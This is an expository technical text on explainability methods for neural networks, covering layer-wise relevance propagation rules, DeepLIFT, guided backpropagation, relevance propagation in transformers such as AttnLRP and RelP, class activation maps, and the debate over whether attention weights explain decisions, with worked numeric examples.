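LRP-0 becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron receives 10 and -9.9, the sum is only 0.1, and a relevance of 1 turns into 100 for one input and -99 for the other. The epsilon rule prevents this by moving the denominator away from zero:

R_j = Σ_k z_jk / (z_k + ε · sign(z_k)) · R_k

With ε = 1, the two inputs get relevance scores of about 9.1 and -9. The stabiliser ε absorbs the rest of the relevance, and a very large ε absorbs nearly all the relevance.

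The gamma rule favours positive contributions. It adds γ times the positive part of each weight, written w⁺:

R_j = Σ_k a_j(w_jk + γw⁺_jk) / Σ_j a_j(w_jk + γw⁺_jk) · R_k

The sum in the denominator includes the bias. With γ = 1, the positive contributions in the small network double to 4 and 2 while the bias stays at -1. The new sum is 5, so x1 gets 4/5 of the relevance, x2 gets 2/5 and the bias gets -1/5. As γ grows, the bias's share shrinks towards zero.

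The alpha-beta rule handles positive and negative contributions separately:

R_j = Σ_k (α · z⁺_jk / z⁺_k - β · z⁻_jk / z⁻_k) R_k

Here z⁺_k is the sum of the positive contributions to neuron k and z⁻_k is the sum of the negative ones, with the bias included in whichever sum matches its sign. According to *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016), setting α - β = 1 ensures conservation. (Bach and colleagues write the rule with a plus sign, so their condition is α + β = 1.) *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) interprets the second term as "counter-relevance", which is assigned to the inputs that reduced the neuron's activation. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 removes this term and gives the z⁺ rule, which divides relevance among positive contributions only.

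The table also applies the rules to max(0, x1 - x2) at (3, 1), where the output is again 2 but x2 lowers it.

| Rule | Small network: x1, x2 | Small network: bias | max(0, x1 - x2): x1, x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 2, 1 | -1 | 3, -1 |
| Epsilon, ε = 2 | 1, 0.5 | -0.5 | 1.5, -0.5 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1.6, 0.8 | -0.4 | 2.4, -0.4 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 2.67, 1.33 | -2 | 4, -2 |
| z⁺, or gamma with very large γ | 1.33, 0.67 | 0 | 2, 0 |

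In the small network, every rule gives x1 twice as much relevance as x2, and the rules differ only in how they treat the negative bias. In the other network, the relevance of x2 ranges from -2 to 0 depending on the rule. Someone who saw only the z⁺ result would not learn that x2 lowered the score.

### Why different layers get different rules

Rules that favour positive contributions produce smoother maps. At (1, 0.01) the small network is barely above its bend, with an output of 0.01. LRP-0 gives x1 a relevance of 1 at this point and 0 just below the bend, though the output hardly changes. The gamma rule with γ = 1 gives x1 only about 0.02 at the same point, so its relevance changes very little across the bend. Samek and colleagues compare this effect to SmoothGrad, except that LRP needs only one backward pass.

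The difference also appears in large networks. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) tested the rules on the image classifier VGG-16 using noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001. The LRP-0 map changed by 1.5%, while the maps from the other rules changed by 0.06% to 0.11%.

This stability comes with a loss of negative evidence, so practitioners often combine rules. Samek and colleagues recommend the gamma rule for the lower convolutional layers and LRP-0 or the epsilon rule for other layers. For microscope images of tissue, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* similarly uses the epsilon rule for the final, fully connected layer and the alpha-beta rule for the convolutions.

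The input layer may need its own rule, because a black pixel with the value zero receives no relevance under the rules above. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tried several alternatives, including the box rule, which compares each pixel with the lowest and highest possible values. Under this rule, a black pixel can receive relevance if brightening it would have lowered the score.

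*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* treats the rule for each layer as a design choice that users should justify. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, object that there is no principled way to make this choice. They quote a 2019 overview by developers of LRP that advises users to ask people which kind of explanation they find most understandable. This tests whether an explanation seems plausible to people, but a plausible map may still misrepresent the network.

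LRP also takes more work to set up than a gradient, because the software needs a rule for every type of layer. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) reduces this work by running LRP on the record of operations that standard software already keeps for computing gradients. In language models, attention and normalisation layers also break conservation unless they have special rules, as *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes.

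### Deep Taylor decomposition

LRP's developers proposed deep Taylor decomposition as a theoretical justification for the rules. A Taylor expansion uses a function's slope to estimate how much the function changes between two points. Deep Taylor decomposition treats each neuron's relevance as a function of the neuron's inputs and applies a Taylor expansion to it. The method looks for a root point, where this relevance is zero. Each input's share of the relevance is then the slope for that input multiplied by the input's distance from its value at the root point.

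In the small network, every point on the line x1 + x2 = 1 is a root point. Moving from (2, 1) straight towards the origin reaches this line at (2/3, 1/3). The distances along x1 and x2 are 4/3 and 2/3, and both slopes are 1, so the inputs receive 4/3 and 2/3, as under the z⁺ rule. But the nearest root point is (1, 0), which gives each input 1. The theory was meant to determine how to divide the output of 2 between the inputs, but it permits both of these divisions.

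Sixt and Landgraf show that this freedom is a general problem. If the root points stay fixed while the input changes slightly, deep Taylor decomposition reduces to the network's ordinary gradient times the distance from the root point. It then offers no protection against erratic slopes, although it was developed partly for that purpose. If the root points move with the input, a suitable choice of them can justify any explanation, whereas Shapley values follow uniquely from their axioms.

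Their other main objection is that the expansion is exact only if the root point and the input lie in the same linear region, an area in which the network's gradient does not change. Sixt and Landgraf tested this on a small, untrained three-layer network with 1,000 random inputs. Under the gamma rule with γ = 1, only 39% of the root points had the same gradient as the input. In 14% of cases, the network's output was exactly the same at the root point and the input, so the difference between the two points could not explain the output. These results disprove a general guarantee, but they do not show how often trained networks have the problem. Sixt and Landgraf expect it to be worse in deeper networks, which have many more regions.

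Samek and colleagues present the theory more cautiously. They say a neuron's true relevance function is usually too complex to expand, so the method replaces it with a simpler approximation. The theory therefore motivates the rules more than it proves them correct.

*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* offers a different foundation for propagation rules. It proves that LRP-0, the z⁺ rule and the alpha-beta rule are each the unique solution to an optimization problem that keeps the division of relevance as close as possible to a reference. But each rule has its own reference, so the user still has to choose one, and the choice affects the signs of the map, the bias's share and the map's faithfulness.

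### DeepLIFT: comparison with a reference input

DeepLIFT, from 2017, replaces slopes with differences between two runs of the network, one on the real input and one on a reference input that serves as a baseline. Its Rescale rule divides the change in each neuron's output by the change in its summed input, and uses this ratio where a gradient method would use the slope.

With (0, 0) as the reference, the sum inside the small network's neuron rises from -1 to 2, while its output rises from 0 to 2. The ratio of the output's change to the sum's change is 2/3. Multiplying the input changes of 2 and 1 by this ratio gives contributions of 4/3 and 2/3, which add up to the full output of 2.

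DeepLIFT also handles saturation, which makes LRP fail in the redundant network, 1 - max(0, 1 - x1 - x2). At (1, 1) the hidden neuron outputs zero, so it contributes nothing to the score, and every LRP rule in the table gives both inputs zero. DeepLIFT uses the change in the hidden neuron's output, which fell from 1 to 0 as the sum inside it fell from 1 to -1. The ratio of the two changes is 1/2, so each input gets 1/2.

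### When propagation matches gradient methods

In a network built from ReLU units, linear layers and max-pooling (which keeps the largest of several values), LRP-0 gives the same result as gradient times input. If the network also has no biases, both equal Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero, because the gradient is constant along the line from zero to the input. The small network has a bias, so LRP-0 gives (2, 1) and Integrated Gradients gives (4/3, 2/3).

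DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients agree on the small network because it has only one ReLU unit, but they can differ on networks with more layers. Sarpong and Commey report that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule approaches Integrated Gradients as the steps between the reference and the input shrink.

The two equivalent networks from the previous section, which both return 1 at (3, 1), show the difference.

| Method | max(0, max(0, x1) - 1 - max(0, x2)) | max(0, max(0, x1 - 1) - max(0, x2)) |
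|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5, -0.5 | 1.5, -0.5 |
| LRP-0 | 3, -1 | 3, -1 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1.5, -0.25 | 1.6, -0.33 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 1.5, -0.5 | 2, -1 |

LRP-0 satisfies implementation invariance here because it equals gradient times input, but the gamma rule and DeepLIFT do not satisfy it. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. Someone who wants to know how this particular network arrives at its score may accept different explanations for networks that compute the same function but are wired differently, while someone who cares only about the function has no reason to accept them.

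### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Deconvolution and guided backpropagation, two older methods, also alter the backward pass but do not try to conserve relevance. An ordinary gradient passes back through a ReLU unit only if the unit was active in the forward run. Deconvolution, which Zeiler and Fergus used in the work that introduced occlusion, passes back only positive values, whether or not the unit was active. Guided backpropagation passes a value back only if it is positive and the unit was active.

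At (2, 1), guided backpropagation and deconvolution both return the small network's ordinary gradient, (1, 1). At (0, 0), where the unit is inactive, guided backpropagation returns zeros but deconvolution still returns (1, 1), so the deconvolution map is the same whether the output is 2 or 0. In the redundant network, the only path from the inputs to the output starts with a negative weight, so both methods return zeros for every input.

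### Maps that hardly depend on the later layers

The last layers of a classifier determine which class it picks, so an explanation should change when those layers change. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that many methods that alter the backward pass fail this requirement. In one example, the z⁺ rule produced almost identical maps for VGG-16's "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" scores on the same photograph.

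They then compared maps for the correct answer and a random one on 200 photographs, using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. The affected methods scored very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. The affected methods included the z⁺ rule, the alpha-beta rule with the common setting α = 2 and β = 1, deconvolution and guided backpropagation. Replacing the weights of the later layers with random numbers, a test covered in a later section, divided the methods in the same way.

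For the z⁺ rule, the cause is repeated mixing. Suppose each layer has two neurons, A and B, and the rule always sends 70% of A's relevance to the A below and 30% to the B below. It sends 40% of B's relevance to the A below and 60% to the B below. Three layers down, A has 58% of the relevance if it all started at A, and 56% if it all started at B. After five layers the two figures differ by less than a quarter of a percentage point, so we can no longer tell from the result where the relevance started.

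Sixt and colleagues proved that long chains of such non-negative shares generally behave this way. In the limit, the later layers can change only the overall scale of the map, and even that difference disappears because heatmaps are usually rescaled before display. They tested this by starting the backward pass from pairs of random relevance values. For most of the altered methods, the two results were almost perfectly aligned at the first layers, even in a network with six layers.

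Negative shares can prevent this. If A sends 300% of its relevance to one neuron and -200% to the other, while B does the reverse, the difference between the two starting points grows instead of shrinking. LRP-0 and ordinary gradients avoid the problem for this reason. DeepLIFT was the only altered backward pass that avoided it. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, and when Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, it failed too. The alpha-beta rule can avoid the problem with large enough values of α and β, but its maps become noisy. The gamma rule keeps some negative shares when γ is moderate and approaches the z⁺ rule as γ grows.

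Using LRP-0 for the last layers and the z⁺ or alpha-beta rule for the convolutions is only a partial remedy. In VGG-16, the maps then respond to the chosen answer, but the later layers can only brighten or dim whole areas, not change which details stand out within them. In ResNet-50, the combination didn't solve the problem, partly because the network averages over all positions just before its last layer.

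Another remedy is to explain a different quantity. Samek and colleagues give the example of a picture in which a car and a locomotive both raise the logit for "passenger car". When they instead explain the log of the probability of "passenger car" divided by the probability of all other answers, the locomotive gets negative relevance because it is evidence for a competing answer.

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* seemed to contradict the finding. It tested a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects, and the z⁺ rule highlighted the objects each question was about. The work suggested that the problem might dominate only in networks with very many layers.

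Sixt and Landgraf trained a similar network and compared 1,000 maps. The map changed when they asked a different question, but looked the same when they explained a wrong answer to the same question. They attribute this to the network's design, which combines the question with the picture's features before the later layers, so information about the question reaches the map without passing back through those layers. A map can therefore highlight the right object without explaining the answer.

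In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) offer a different explanation, which also covers guided backpropagation. Removing negative terms from the backward pass leaves mostly the weights of neurons that responded to the input, and their weighted sum tends to resemble the input. They prove that, for a wide random layer, the map is approximately a copy of the input. Replacing the later layers' weights with random ones preserves this resemblance, so the map barely changes.

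To compare the two accounts, Zheng and colleagues set most of the weights in the top layers of VGG-16 to zero. The maps lost much of their content, although Zheng and colleagues read the mixing account as predicting no change. However, the theorem of Sixt and colleagues doesn't cover layers in which some neurons pass on nothing or their shares do not overlap, and deleting most of the weights can create such layers. The experiment shows that drastic damage to the network can change the maps, but it doesn't refute the theorem. Both accounts imply that users should not rely on the z⁺ rule alone to learn why a network gave one answer rather than another.

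### Following relevance through chosen hidden units

A heatmap shows where the relevant evidence is, but not what the network recognised there. If the heatmap highlights a bird's head, the reason could be its shape, its colour or the eye. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues introduced concept relevance propagation in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2023). The method separates these possibilities by following relevance through chosen hidden units.

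In an image network, these units are usually channels, each of which applies one filter at every position in the image. The method runs LRP down to a hidden layer and adds up the relevance in each channel. It then keeps the relevance of one channel, sets the others to zero and continues down to the pixels. This map shows where that channel's evidence lies, and its total measures how much the channel contributed. The backward pass is linear once the forward run is fixed, so the maps for all the channels in a layer add up to the ordinary LRP map.

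To find out what a channel represents, Achtibat and colleagues collect the images in which it received the most relevance for a given answer. Earlier work usually collected the images that activated the channel most strongly, but a channel can be highly active without affecting the decision. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a woodpecker, the ordinary map highlighted mainly the head. The separate maps showed channels for a red spot and black eyes there, but the most relevant feature was the dotted pattern of the plumage.

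The method can also trace a channel back to channels in lower layers. In a photograph of a bee-eater, Achtibat and colleagues traced a channel they called "animal on branch" to others that responded to horizontal wood and colourful feathers. Such names are the researchers' interpretations of the example images, and a channel need not correspond to a single idea that people have a word for.

The maps also depend on the propagation rules below the chosen layer. If these are z⁺ rules, maps for different channels may differ in location but show much the same detail within each area, judging by the argument of Sixt and colleagues. The channel's total relevance does not depend on those lower layers, so it avoids this problem. Switching a channel off and running the network again also tests its importance directly. Achtibat and colleagues did this for channels that responded to an accidental pattern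 in the training data, to find out how much the network's answer depended on that pattern.

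## How does propagation work in transformers and language models?

Large language models are mostly transformers, networks that exchange information between tokens through a step called attention. From each token, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update token j, it multiplies the query of j with the key of every token i, which gives a score Z_ji. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights A_ji that add up to 1, and the output O is the average of the values under those weights:

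Z = QKᵀ / √d, A = softmax(Z), O = AV

Here d is the length of each key. Suppose two tokens have scores of 1.1 and 0, and their values are the single numbers 3 and -1. The weights are then about 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is 0.75 × 3 - 0.25 × 1 = 2.

### Why the older rules do not fit

The propagation rules in the previous section divide up a sum in which each term is an activation times a fixed weight. Attention multiplies two activations, the attention weights A and the values V. Both depend on the input, so it is unclear how much credit each should get. For a product ab, gradient times input assigns the full ab to each factor, so the total credit is twice the output.

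Softmax causes a different problem because it produces equal, positive weights even when all scores are zero. There is therefore no natural way to trace relevance from the weights back to the scores.

Transformers also normalise their activations, dividing them by a measure of their overall size. A simplified version might divide the values 3 and 4 by their length, 5, so that the first output is 0.6. Doubling both inputs would leave this output unchanged, so the relevance scores from gradient times input add up to zero, with 0.384 for the first value and -0.384 for the second.

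*XAI for Transformers* (2022) attributes most of the unreliability of earlier explanations to attention and normalisation, and proposes holding some quantities constant during the backward pass. For example, normalising the vector (3, 4) divides each value by the vector's length, 5, so the first output is 0.6. If the length is held constant, the first value gets credit for the full 0.6 and the second gets none.

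### CP-LRP and AttnLRP

The method from *XAI for Transformers*, known as CP-LRP (conservative propagation), also holds the attention weights constant. The values then play the part of ordinary activations and receive all the relevance:

R(V_ip) = Σ_j (A_ji V_ip / O_jp) · R(O_jp), R(A_ji) = 0

The index p numbers the entries of each value. In the example, the two values receive 2.25 and -0.25.

This shows what the attended tokens contributed, but not why attention favoured one over the other. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, therefore split the relevance equally between the two factors:

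R(A_ji) = Σ_p (A_ji V_ip / 2O_jp) · R(O_jp)

R(V_ip) = Σ_j (A_ji V_ip / 2O_jp) · R(O_jp)

In practice, a small stabiliser keeps the denominators away from zero, as in the epsilon rule. The weights' half continues through softmax to the scores:

R(Z_ji) = Z_ji · (R(A_ji) - A_ji Σ_k R(A_jk))

A last equal split divides each score's relevance between the query and the key. The table shows where the output of 2 goes.

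| Method | First value | Second value | Query and keys | Lost at softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 2.25 | -0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| AttnLRP | 1.125 | -0.125 | 0.41 | 0.59 |

Because of this loss, AttnLRP does not fully conserve relevance. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) defend this in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* by comparing softmax to a layer with a bias, which also produces output from zero input and absorbs relevance.

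Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on models including Llama 2 and Mixtral and found it more faithful than the alternatives. AttnLRP needs about as much computation as one backward pass.

### The order of multiplication matters

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that equal splitting gives different results depending on how a network groups a multiplication, using the example 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the rule first gives 12 to the bracket and 12 to the 4, then divides the bracket's 12 equally, so the three numbers receive (6, 6, 12). If the network computes 2 × (3 × 4), they receive (12, 6, 6).

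AttnLRP violates implementation invariance because it gives different scores to two networks that compute the same function. Leave-one-out gives 24 to each number under either bracketing, because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero. Those scores add up to 72 rather than 24, so they are not complete. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives 8 to each number, so its scores are complete and don't depend on the brackets. Holding factors constant, as CP-LRP does, would still be arbitrary here, because all 24 would go to whichever number was not held constant.

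In standard attention, softmax is applied between the two matrix products, so they can't be regrouped. You et al. therefore tested linear attention, which omits softmax and can compute either (QKᵀ)V or Q(KᵀV). They gave two such networks the same weights and had them classify handwritten digits. The networks always gave the same answers, but AttnLRP's maps for the two correlated at only 0.79. Neither network's maps matched leave-one-out, with correlations of 0.07 and -0.07. Integrated Gradients produced identical maps for both networks, but these correlated with leave-one-out at -0.37, so a method can be consistent across equivalent networks and still disagree with leave-one-out.

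For convolutional networks, merging certain normalisation layers into their neighbours before running LRP partly solves the problem. You et al. suggest similarly treating larger attention blocks as single units, but have not developed a method for doing so. Sarpong and Commey note another gap in LRP's guarantees: under some rules, an input that never affects the output can still receive relevance.

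### Agreement with leave-one-out in BERT

You et al. also compared the two variants on 12-layer BERT models trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, using single sentences from SST and whole reviews from IMDB. For leave-one-out, they hid one token at a time from attention and recorded the drop in the logit.

The example above shows why neither variant should exactly match the effect of hiding a token. Hiding the first token moves all the attention to the second, so the output falls from 2 to -1, a drop of 3. Hiding the second raises the output to 3, a drop of -1. The CP-LRP scores of 2.25 and -0.25 have the right signs but leave out this shift of attention. AttnLRP accounts for attention only through the slope of softmax at the current scores, which can give a very inaccurate estimate of the effect of removing a whole token.

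The second measure in the table is a deletion test. It removes tokens in order of relevance in two runs, the first starting with the least relevant and the second with the most relevant. It then subtracts the model's average score in the second run from its average score in the first. A large difference means the explanation separates important tokens from unimportant ones.

| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: deletion gap | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: deletion gap |
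|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | -0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | -0.72 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP does on SST, but the two variants are nearly tied on IMDB. AttnLRP has the larger deletion gap only on SST, because removing the most relevant tokens first cuts the score to 0.05, against 0.22 for CP-LRP. CP-LRP preserves the score better when the least relevant tokens are removed first.

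You et al. do not explain why AttnLRP performs best on this test. A likely reason is that leave-one-out removes one token at a time, and so underrates words that provide the same evidence, while the deletion test removes many tokens together. Consistent with this, leave-one-out's own deletion gap is slightly below that of both LRP variants on SST and less than half of theirs on IMDB. Close agreement with leave-one-out is therefore weak evidence that an explanation will do well when many tokens are removed.

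To locate the problem, You and colleagues applied CP-LRP to some layers and AttnLRP to the rest. On SST, using CP-LRP in layers 7 to 12 raised the correlation with leave-one-out from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly more than using it in every layer. Using it in layers 1 to 6 raised the correlation only to 0.29. The best single layer to change was the tenth, which gave 0.32.

On IMDB, by contrast, the correlation peaked at 0.30 when CP-LRP covered roughly the first seven to nine layers, and using CP-LRP only in the last two lowered the correlation to 0.20. The evidence for bypassing softmax in the later layers therefore comes mainly from short sentences and one model.

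### Finding the subject of a sentence

Arras and colleagues tested explanations on about 28,500 Wikipedia sentences in which a misleading noun stands between the subject and the verb, as in "The dog behind the cars runs". They explained the difference between the model's logits for the singular and plural verb forms. The table gives the share of sentences in which the subject was among the two tokens with the highest relevance.

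| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with constant attention weights | 69% | 74% | 82% | 69% | 75% |
| AttnLRP | 78% | 71% | 78% | 88% | 89% |
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 87% | 89% | 69% | 61% |
| Gradient times input | 29% | 26% | 32% | 37% | 38% |

ALTI-Logit also holds the attention weights constant, but does not trace relevance back through the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes each token separately. It did best on GPT-2, while AttnLRP did best on Llama. Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference, since the models have mostly similar components. They counted only sentences that the model got right, but a model can pick the right verb partly from other clues, so highlighting the subject does not prove that an explanation is faithful.

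They also simplified the software so that one can mark chosen quantities as constants, compute an ordinary gradient and multiply it by the activations, instead of writing a separate backward pass for every layer. For a product ab, treating half the product as a constant gives each factor half the relevance. On the models they timed, the change made AttnLRP about 1.5 to 2 times faster than its original implementation.

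The best division of relevance may vary between models. CP-LRP sends all of it through the values, while AttnLRP sends half through the values and, before the loss at softmax, a quarter each through the queries and keys. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) makes these shares adjustable. On three datasets with Llama 3.1 8B, its method identified important tokens better than attention weights, Integrated Gradients and several other methods. The comparison did not include CP-LRP or AttnLRP, so it doesn't show whether adjustable shares improve on fixed ones.

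### Relevance for word order

Attention by itself ignores the order of the tokens, so transformers add information about position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that earlier LRP variants gave this information no relevance of its own. Some models add a position vector P_i to each token's vector E_i. Bakish and colleagues divide the relevance of the sum z_i in proportion:

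R(P_i) = P_i / (P_i + E_i) · R(z_i)

Llama and many other models instead rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The rotation then gets half the relevance of each rotated query and key. Bakish and colleagues add up the positive relevance from all layers and combine it with the positive relevance of the token itself. This discards negative relevance, so the final map cannot show evidence against an answer.

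For Llama 2 7B trained to classify IMDB reviews, adding position relevance to AttnLRP lowered one error measure on partly masked reviews from 7.63 to 6.52. Position relevance alone gave 6.79, also better than AttnLRP. The relevance of the queries and keys also depends on which words they represent, so this result does not mean that the model relies mostly on word order.

The gains were smaller elsewhere. When Llama 3 8B predicted the next token of Wikipedia text, a score (higher is better) rose only from 0.559 to 0.562. On image transformers of three sizes, the method was better at identifying patches the model didn't need. But when the most relevant patches were removed first, it trailed AttnLRP in half of the comparisons, by up to 1.2 points.

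### Rules for single operations

*Always Keep Your Promises* presents DynamicLRP, a method that works on the software's record of operations. It assigns rules to basic steps such as addition and matrix multiplication instead of to whole layers. Rules for 47 types of operation covered 99.92% of the 31,465 steps in 15 networks for text, images and sound.

The software doesn't record some of the values LRP needs. For example, it doesn't store a and b when it computes a + b, because the slopes are always 1. DynamicLRP postpones the division at such a step, continues backwards until it finds stored values from which it can reconstruct a and b, and then completes the division.

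On an image transformer, DynamicLRP matched AttnLRP's deletion gap of 1.46 and was faster, processing 9.7 images a second to AttnLRP's 6.0, but it needed more memory. In this test it skipped softmax and sent relevance only through the final product in attention, so the result isn't evidence for the full AttnLRP rule. On VGG-16, DynamicLRP's gap was 1.77, compared with 1.69 for an established LRP program.

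In a question-answering test, the token with the most relevance lay inside the model's predicted answer 97% of the time for RoBERTa and 99% for Flan-T5. This is only limited evidence that the maps explain the predictions, because a map can highlight the answer without showing which surrounding words led the model to it. Broad coverage also doesn't solve the problem of implementation invariance, because the rules still depend on the order in which a network performs its operations.

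### Finding components inside a language model

Relevance can also identify the internal components that produce a behaviour. The standard test, activation patching, runs a model on two prompts. One might be "Then, Tom and Mary went to the shop. Tom gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary", and the other swaps the names' roles. Researchers replace one component's output in the first run with its output from the second and measure how the model's preference between the names changes. This shows the component's effect directly, but requires a separate run for each component.

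Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each component's output by the gradient. Relevance patching, or RelP, from Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP:

estimated effect = (n(x_patch) - n(x_original)) · ρ

Here n(x) is the component's output on prompt x, and ρ is the factor by which LRP multiplies an activation to get its relevance. RelP holds attention weights and normalising factors constant, as CP-LRP does, and halves the relevance at other products. Like attribution patching, it needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

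Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts and eight models. For the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP's advantage was smaller for attention outputs, which suggests that its rules for attention still need improvement.

RelP was also used to find the components of Pythia-70M, a small language model, that make verbs agree with their subjects. The sets of components it found were about as faithful as those from Integrated Gradients, which needed ten steps along its path. About 100 sparse autoencoder features accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. These tests cover models of up to 7 billion parameters and behaviours that show up in a single next token. RelP also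 needs a suitable second prompt, which may not exist for a long, free-form answer.

### Changing relevance while a model writes

Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, use AttnLRP to change a model's output as well as explain it. Models that describe pictures sometimes mention objects that are not there. Allouche and Keshet found that such errors often occur when the picture receives little relevance compared with the text. At each step of writing, their method slightly adjusts the keys and values to move relevance towards the picture, while a penalty keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones. It discards the adjustments before the next step. (They call the method LIME, but it has nothing to do with local surrogates.)

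On yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, this raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 7B from 79.8% to 87.9%. The best competing method reached 87.0% without using LRP. In longer descriptions, the share of sentences mentioning a non-existent object fell from 52% to 42.7%, but the share of real objects that the model mentioned also fell, from 75.2% to 72%.

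## Which explanations depend on a particular architecture?

LRP needed new rules for attention, but it remains the same method in every network. Other explanations are harder to transfer between architectures. Class activation maps and attention heatmaps use a component that only certain networks contain. Additive models, BagNet and B-cos networks are built so that the whole output splits exactly into contributions from the input.

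### Class activation mapping

The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a grid of responses for each unit, showing how strongly the unit responds at each position. Some networks then apply global average pooling, which replaces each grid with its average, and compute every class score as a weighted sum of these averages. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, showed that this ending lets one trace a score back to positions in the picture. Let f_k(x, y) be the response of unit k at position (x, y), and w_k the unit's weight for class c. Apart from a constant factor, the class score is

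S_c = Σ_k w_k Σ_(x,y) f_k(x, y) = Σ_(x,y) Σ_k w_k f_k(x, y)

The two forms differ only in the order of addition. The inner sum of the second form is the class activation map:

M_c(x, y) = Σ_k w_k f_k(x, y)

The entries of a class activation map add up to the class score. In one photograph of a building, the map for "dome" highlighted the rounded upper part, while the map for "palace" highlighted the flat part below.

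A network that doesn't end this way has to be modified and retrained. Zhou and colleagues removed the last layers of three well-known classifiers, added the pooling step and retrained them, which in most cases lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points.

Grad-CAM avoids the rebuilding by replacing each weight w_k with the average slope of the class score with respect to that unit's responses:

α_k = (1/n) Σ_(x,y) ∂S_c/∂f_k(x, y)

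M_c(x, y) = max(0, Σ_k α_k f_k(x, y))

Here n is the number of positions. In a network that already ends in global average pooling, α_k equals w_k up to a constant, so the two methods differ only in that Grad-CAM discards negative evidence. In other networks, the map may not add up to the score. Suppose a single unit responds with 2 at one position and 1 at another, and the score is max(0, sum - 1). Both slopes are 1, so the map is (2, 1), which sums to 3, but the score is 2. Gradient times input gave the same surplus for the small network.

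Both kinds of map are also coarse. Zhou and colleagues worked with grids of about 14 by 14 positions and enlarged them to the size of the photograph. Brendel and Bethge (2019) point out in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* that the responses in such a grid depend on the whole image, so it is unclear how a grid position relates to the pixels beneath it. The sum is therefore exact for the last layer's responses but not for parts of the photograph.

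### Do attention weights explain a decision?

Many researchers have presented attention weights as shares of responsibility for a prediction, because the weights are positive and add up to 1. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this interpretation on recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and keep a running summary. An attention layer then takes a weighted average of the summaries from all positions.

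Jain and Wallace first compared the attention weights with two other measures of importance. For film reviews, the rank correlation was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.3 with leave-one-out. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple one that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65. They suspect the recurrent network's running summaries cause the difference. The summary at the word "waste" may contain information from the whole review, so a large weight there need not mean that the word itself mattered.

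Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights of trained networks and left everything else alone. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the prediction almost the same. For one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative ones emphasised "was", yet both gave a score of 0.01. They concluded that a heatmap of either set would be misleading. The main exception was a network that detected diabetes in hospital records. When the patient had diabetes, changing the weights did change the output, probably because a few words were decisive.

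Different attention weights can give the same output when the positions carry the same information. In the previous section's example, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 on the values 3 and -1 gave an output of 2. If both values were 2, every possible pair of weights would give 2. The original example shows another limitation, since the second token lowers the output despite its positive weight.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but disputed the experiments with altered weights. The component that computes a network's attention weights is trained together with the rest of the network, but Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text and did not show that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers one possible explanation, not the only one. The network reduces a 179-word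 review to a single number, so it is unsurprising that many weightings lead to the same result.

They then checked whether the networks needed attention. Making all the attention weights equal lowered the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one set of news articles. Attention hardly matters for such a task, so shuffling the weights reveals little. On the diabetes task, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706.

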